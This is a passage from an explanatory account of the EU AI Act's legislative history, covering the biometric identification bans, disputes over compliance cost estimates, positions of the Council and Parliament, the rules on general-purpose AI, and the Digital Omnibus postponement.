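On 18 June the EDPB and EDPS went further and asked for a ban on using AI to recognise people's faces, voices, gait or other features in publicly accessible spaces, in any context. The ban would cover even shops and stadiums (Fortune, 2021). The two bodies' opinion did not bind the legislators, but the authorities behind it enforce data protection law across the EU.

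The authorities rejected the two distinctions on which the Commission's ban depended. They argued that delayed identification can still do harm, because people may stay away from a protest if they expect the police to identify them from the footage later. They also argued that it matters little who runs the cameras, because private security poses the same threat to privacy.

They also doubted that the exceptions would be used rarely. They argued that, even with authorisation required, there would almost always be enough suspects to justify continuous scanning. The proposal's limits on time and place partly address this, because a judge would have to approve each search. But a large city always has some wanted people, and a series of lawful authorisations could keep the cameras at its main station running most of the year.

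The opinion gave less attention to the missing child. It held that scanning everyone to identify a few people could be disproportionate, and it made no exception for emergencies. Whether that is right depends on how often live identification would rescue someone, and neither the authorities nor von der Leyen gave figures for this.

The authorities also wanted to ban:

- sorting people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or similar traits from their biometric data
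- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- inferring people's emotions, except for certain uses such as health or research

The Commission had treated many of these systems as high-risk, and had subjected some of the others only to a duty to inform people.

### From the proposal to the law in force

In December 2022 the Council adopted a position on the Act despite dissent from Germany and, reportedly, Austria. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* criticised that position for weakening the ban on biometric identification. In June 2023 Parliament, by contrast, voted to ban all live remote biometric identification in public, and to let the police search recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval.

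Parliament did not hold out for this. By November 2023 it was considering limited live use by the police in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The final Act kept the Commission's basic approach to police use but changed all four bans:

| Practice | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
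| Manipulation | Subliminal techniques likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Also purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and any significant harm, including financial harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Age or disability | Also a person's social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | Public authorities and those acting for them | Anyone |
| Live police identification | Suspects in 32 kinds of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least three years; no deadline for authorisation in urgent cases | Suspects in 16 kinds of offence, with a maximum of at least four years; the police must request authorisation within 24 hours |

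Fraud is no longer on the list of offences. If a judge refuses authorisation after an urgent search has begun, the police must stop and delete the results.

The final Act also added four bans. It prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. It also prohibits inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and using biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The data protection authorities did not get the general ban on recognition in public that they wanted, but they got narrower versions of several other bans they had asked for.

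These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes*, from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), reports that several member states are using, testing or planning to use remote identification for policing. In July 2025 police in the German state of Hesse began using live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station to look for missing people, trafficking victims and terrorism suspects.

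A Hungarian law passed in March 2025 has tested the limits of the rules. It lets the authorities ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attend. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, so the exceptions for serious crime cannot justify identifying people live. But if the police compare recorded images later, Article 5 does not apply. The final Act requires authorisation for targeted searches of recorded footage for a suspect, but the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed this and other high-risk duties to December 2027.

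The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The online guide *Chapter II* lists ten prohibitions in the amended Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. In 2021 the Commission had proposed only a duty to label deepfakes.

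## First reactions and the start of the legislative fight

### The first days

The main technology trade associations accepted the proposal's basic design on the day it came out. DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies in Brussels, and its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, had sat on the High-Level Expert Group. In DIGITALEUROPE's *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021), she called the proposal a good baseline but objected to putting software under rules designed for physical products. A toy maker knows how to get a CE marking, but many AI developers are small firms that have never needed one, and they update their products far more often. She doubted that start-up founders in high-risk areas would choose to launch in Europe.

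Bonefeld-Dahl also wanted industry representatives to have equal standing with officials on the new European Artificial Intelligence Board, which would have given companies a say in the advice their own regulators received.

CCIA, an association whose members include large American technology firms, also welcomed the focus on risk. Its vice-president, Christian Borggreen, asked for clearer and narrower rules to avoid red tape, and said that "regulation alone will not make the EU a leader in AI".

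Others in the industry disagreed about how much would change. In *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation*, Kahn (2021) quoted Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that large American technology companies indirectly fund. Mueller called the proposal "a damaging blow" to Europe's hopes of leading in AI. But Sarah Khatry of DataRobot, which helps businesses build predictive software, said many of the company's customers already did this kind of risk assessment and documentation.

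Sarah Chander of EDRi thought the proposal took a stronger stance on fundamental rights than many had expected, given how hard governments and companies had lobbied against binding rules. But she objected to the gaps in the biometric ban. The day after the launch, she also argued in *EU's new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states* that the duties fell mainly on developers and not on the public bodies using their systems, and that most developers would assess themselves.

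One of her examples was iBorderCtrl, a project to detect lies from travellers' faces, on which the EU had spent more than €4 million between 2016 and 2019. Under the proposal, the developer of a lie detector like this would have had to test and document it, while the border agency would mostly have had to follow the instructions. A developer can measure whether the software makes more mistakes with some nationalities, but it can't control which travellers the guards choose to test or what happens to those who fail. The final Act partly met this objection by requiring public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems.

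According to Insurance Journal's *EU Announces Tough Draft Rules on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Patrick Van Eecke, a lawyer at Cooley, predicted years of intense lobbying by companies and even foreign governments. The legislation did take years to pass.

### How much would it cost?

In section 3.3 of its explanatory memorandum, the Commission's cost estimates for each application assumed an average high-risk system costing about €170,000. Suppliers would pay the up-front and verification costs, and users would pay the yearly cost of human oversight. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that compliance would cost the economy as a whole €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

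Three months later, Mueller (2021) estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. His total was more than 60 times the Commission's highest figure.

Mueller took his numbers from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had carried out with two consultancies for the Commission. The CEPS researchers objected to how he used them. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), he had probably taken their estimate that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system and multiplied it by all investment in AI, including systems that the main duties would not cover.

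The table below compares the three sets of assumptions. In the last column, "quality management system" means a company's written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

| | Share of AI that bears the cost | Cost as a share of investment in it | Quality management system for a firm without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 5–15% | 4–5%, plus 2–5% for verification | Left out |
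| Mueller | All of it, in the €31 billion total | 17% | Up to €400,000, including other compliance costs |
| CEPS | 10% | 17% at most | €193,000–€330,000 to set up, then €71,400 a year |

CEPS was right about the biggest error in Mueller's estimate, which counted all AI investment as high-risk. If only 10% is high-risk, his method gives about €3.1 billion, not €31 billion. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary, and that the sectors containing high-risk uses made up as much as 35% of the European economy. But only the listed uses within those sectors are high-risk. Even if 35% of AI investment were high-risk, his total would fall to about €11 billion.

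The corrected figure of €3.1 billion is still six times the Commission's maximum. Most of the remaining gap comes from the difference between 17% and the Commission's 4–5%. The 17% applies to a company that does not yet do any of the required work, whereas the Commission left out work it expected companies to do anyway, such as making sure their products are accurate.

Mueller asked why Europe needed the law if companies were already doing this work. A Commission official answered that people's safety and rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. That is a good answer because a law can force careless firms to improve while costing careful ones very little.

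The Commission's case was weaker for small firms. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said they had left out the cost of quality management systems because most companies making AI already had them. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, which needs such a system under existing law, but much less so for a start-up that sells software for screening job applicants, since no product safety law covers such software. CEPS also accepted that these costs mattered, especially for small firms. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had twice raised the same question about fixed costs.

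Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat MEP, reasonably criticised the Commission for assuming that the staff who did this work would cost only €32 an hour, since AI developers and compliance experts are expensive. But Voss (2022) also misreported the disputed figure, writing that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000", when Mueller had given that amount as an upper limit.

In March 2026, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reported a DIGITALEUROPE estimate that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Nobody could check the estimate against experience, because the high-risk duties, which account for most of the costs in the earlier estimates, did not yet apply.

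### What the governments wanted

Many governments had asked for lighter rules before the proposal existed. In October 2020 ministers from 14 member states, including Denmark, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands but not Germany or Italy, signed a joint paper titled *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. They accepted legislation where existing law left gaps, but preferred self-regulation, voluntary labels and technical standards. They wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule".

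The Commission met that last demand, at least by its own estimate of 5–15%. It rejected voluntary labelling as the main approach. It also classified systems by their use, although the 14 governments had warned that sector and application alone could not determine which risks were serious. They wanted the EU to weigh both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

After the proposal was published, the Council's telecommunications working party examined it. The country holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency chairs these talks and drafts compromises, and Portugal held it until the end of June 2021. Its progress report, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), described general support for the aims and approach, but many delegations found the requirements for high-risk systems rather vague. Some thought the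 definition of AI might include traditional software. The Commission replied that standards would supply the detail, and that it needed to be able to update the list of techniques as technology changed.

Slovenia took over the Council presidency in July 2021. On 14 October telecommunications ministers held their first in-depth debate on the proposal, described in the Council of the European Union's *Informal video conference of telecommunications ministers, 14 October 2021* (2021). They backed a single law for all sectors, but wanted more work on its scope, definitions and rules for the police, and as little burden as possible on small firms. Boštjan Koritnik, the Slovenian minister who chaired the meeting, hoped the law would become a model for the world, as the General Data Protection Regulation had.

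Eighteen member states then sent written comments, and in late November the Slovenian presidency produced a partial compromise text. It covered only the first seven articles and the related annexes in full, but these contained most of what governments were contesting:

| Issue | Commission's proposal | Slovenian compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software that uses a listed technique, including statistical methods | The system must also work out how to reach its goals by learning, reasoning or modelling |
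| National security | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Research and development | No explicit exemption | Exempt, if it is the system's only purpose |
| Police systems | Crime analytics is high-risk | Crime analytics is no longer high-risk |
| Other high-risk uses | Fixed list in eight areas | Adds insurance, pollution control and digital infrastructure |

The new definition would have excluded a spreadsheet that applies a formula an accountant has typed in. The Commission's definition referred broadly to statistical methods, so it was less clear whether it covered such software.

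The presidency based the national security exemption on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The exemption mattered because police and intelligence services can use the same face-matching software, but only the police would have to follow the AI law. The final Act kept the exemption.

The presidency also slightly widened the purposes for which police could identify people in real time. It took crime analytics, which means searching large data sets for hidden patterns and connections between people, off the high-risk list. So governments wanted more freedom for their own police and security services, even as they added commercial uses such as insurance to the list.

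EU governments also agreed with industry on some points. In its progress report of 22 November, the Council of the European Union called the requirement for complete and error-free data almost impossible to meet in most situations. Several governments wanted simpler procedures for small firms, and some thought the fines could be too high for those firms.

### Who would lead in Parliament?

Parliament first gave the proposal to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, to draft amendments for all members to vote on. The committee chose Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, as rapporteur, the lead negotiator who represents Parliament in talks with the Council. Several other committees objected to the committee leading alone. In mid-October, nearly six months after the launch, negotiations inside Parliament still had not begun, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation*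 (2021).

The dispute arose because the Commission had written a product law, which suited the internal market committee, but some of its most controversial provisions concerned policing, migration and data protection. Those subjects belong to the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs.

On 1 December the leaders of the political groups split the lead between these two committees, as Table.Media reported the next day. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, became Benifei's co-rapporteur. The legal affairs committee got sole responsibility for some parts of the text, including transparency and human oversight. Four more committees could give opinions. The two lead committees held their first joint meeting on 25 January 2022, nine months after the proposal, as announced in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022).

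Sharing the lead gave members concerned with civil liberties much more influence over the text. In May 2022 the two rapporteurs presented a draft that lengthened the list of high-risk uses and kept a very broad definition of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. Parliament was therefore moving away from the Council's position on the definition.

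The committees had the same argument when the Commission proposed amending the Act in 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* that Parliament settled it the same way.

### AI without an intended purpose

Boine and Rolnick (2023) pointed out in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* that a system's tier depends on its intended purpose. This works for software sold to screen job applicants, but it works badly for general-purpose AI, such as a language model that can write poems, summarise contracts or rank job applicants, because the developer has not chosen one use.

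Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment service on a large company's model and sells the service under its own name. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must show that the training data were suitable and check them for bias. But it may never have seen those data. The company that has them may have no duties, because it did not sell the model for recruitment.

Ten industry groups, including CCIA and associations of delivery and ride-hailing platforms, sent a letter on 4 October 2021, ZPP's *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Proposal for an AI Act* (2021). They were concerned for developers who publish open-source models or let other companies use their models through an API, a connection between one company's software and another's. A customer might put such a model to a high-risk use that the developer did not intend. Their example was police use of a tool for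 detecting deepfakes. They argued that the developer often had neither the knowledge nor the means to meet the law's requirements for that use.

They had a good case about use, since a developer can't monitor a police investigation it knows nothing about. Their case about the model itself was weaker, because only the developer knows how it trained the model and what tests it ran, and customers can't reconstruct this afterwards.

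The Slovenian compromise nevertheless gave developers nearly everything they had asked for on this point. Under its new Article 52a, releasing a general-purpose system would not in itself create any duties. Anyone who used it for a high-risk purpose, or built it into a high-risk product, would become the provider. In the recruitment example, all the duties would fall on the small firm. The Council of the European Union gave the firm no matching right to information from the model's developer.

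The argument over general-purpose systems was a technical one until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Millions of people were soon using a system that did not fit any single entry on the high-risk list. The Council's position, adopted a week later, would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had worked out how. In June 2023 Parliament went further and voted for separate duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models that others build on.

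Industry now defended the Commission's original approach. In February 2023, fourteen groups, from carmakers and insurers to makers of garden machinery, had urged Parliament not to depart significantly from it in EuroCommerce's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), though they also wanted a narrower definition of AI and a shorter list of high-risk uses than the Commission had proposed. According to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*, about fifteen associations asked negotiators that September to let developers prohibit high-risk uses of their systems or limit their liability for what others did with them.

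Rights groups also appealed to the original text when negotiators were considering exceptions for some systems on the high-risk list. Amnesty International and 117 other organisations objected to the exceptions in *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* and blamed them on lobbying by large technology companies. The final Act nevertheless lets a provider decide that a listed system is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people.

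General-purpose models were still a main point of disagreement in the last weeks of negotiation. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for the models' developers instead of binding duties. On 23 November 2023, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) argued that the Act should regulate high-risk uses rather than particular technologies. The negotiators chose binding duties anyway. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and give companies that build on them the information they need. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the economy or society.

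### From proposal to postponement

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes the proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the final Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act comes into force |
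| 2 February 2025 | The bans start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus comes into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification apps starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, are due to apply |
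| 2 August 2028 | The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, are due to apply |

The Digital Omnibus came into force six days before the duties for listed uses would otherwise have applied, from 2 August 2026. The Council had given its final approval only on 29 June, according to CMS (2026), a law firm. The amendment delayed these duties by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year.

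The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presented the change as a simplification. The Commission wanted more time mainly because the harmonised standards were late and many member states had been slow to appoint their authorities. In 2021 it had told governments worried about vague requirements that standards would fill in the details, but five years later companies were still waiting for many of those standards.

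The delay covers only part of the Act. The National Law Review called the Omnibus the Act's first substantive amendment and warned companies against treating it as a general pause. But the high-risk duties will not apply to screening job applicants, assessing borrowers and most of the other uses on the 2021 list until more than six and a half years after Vestager and Breton presented the proposal.
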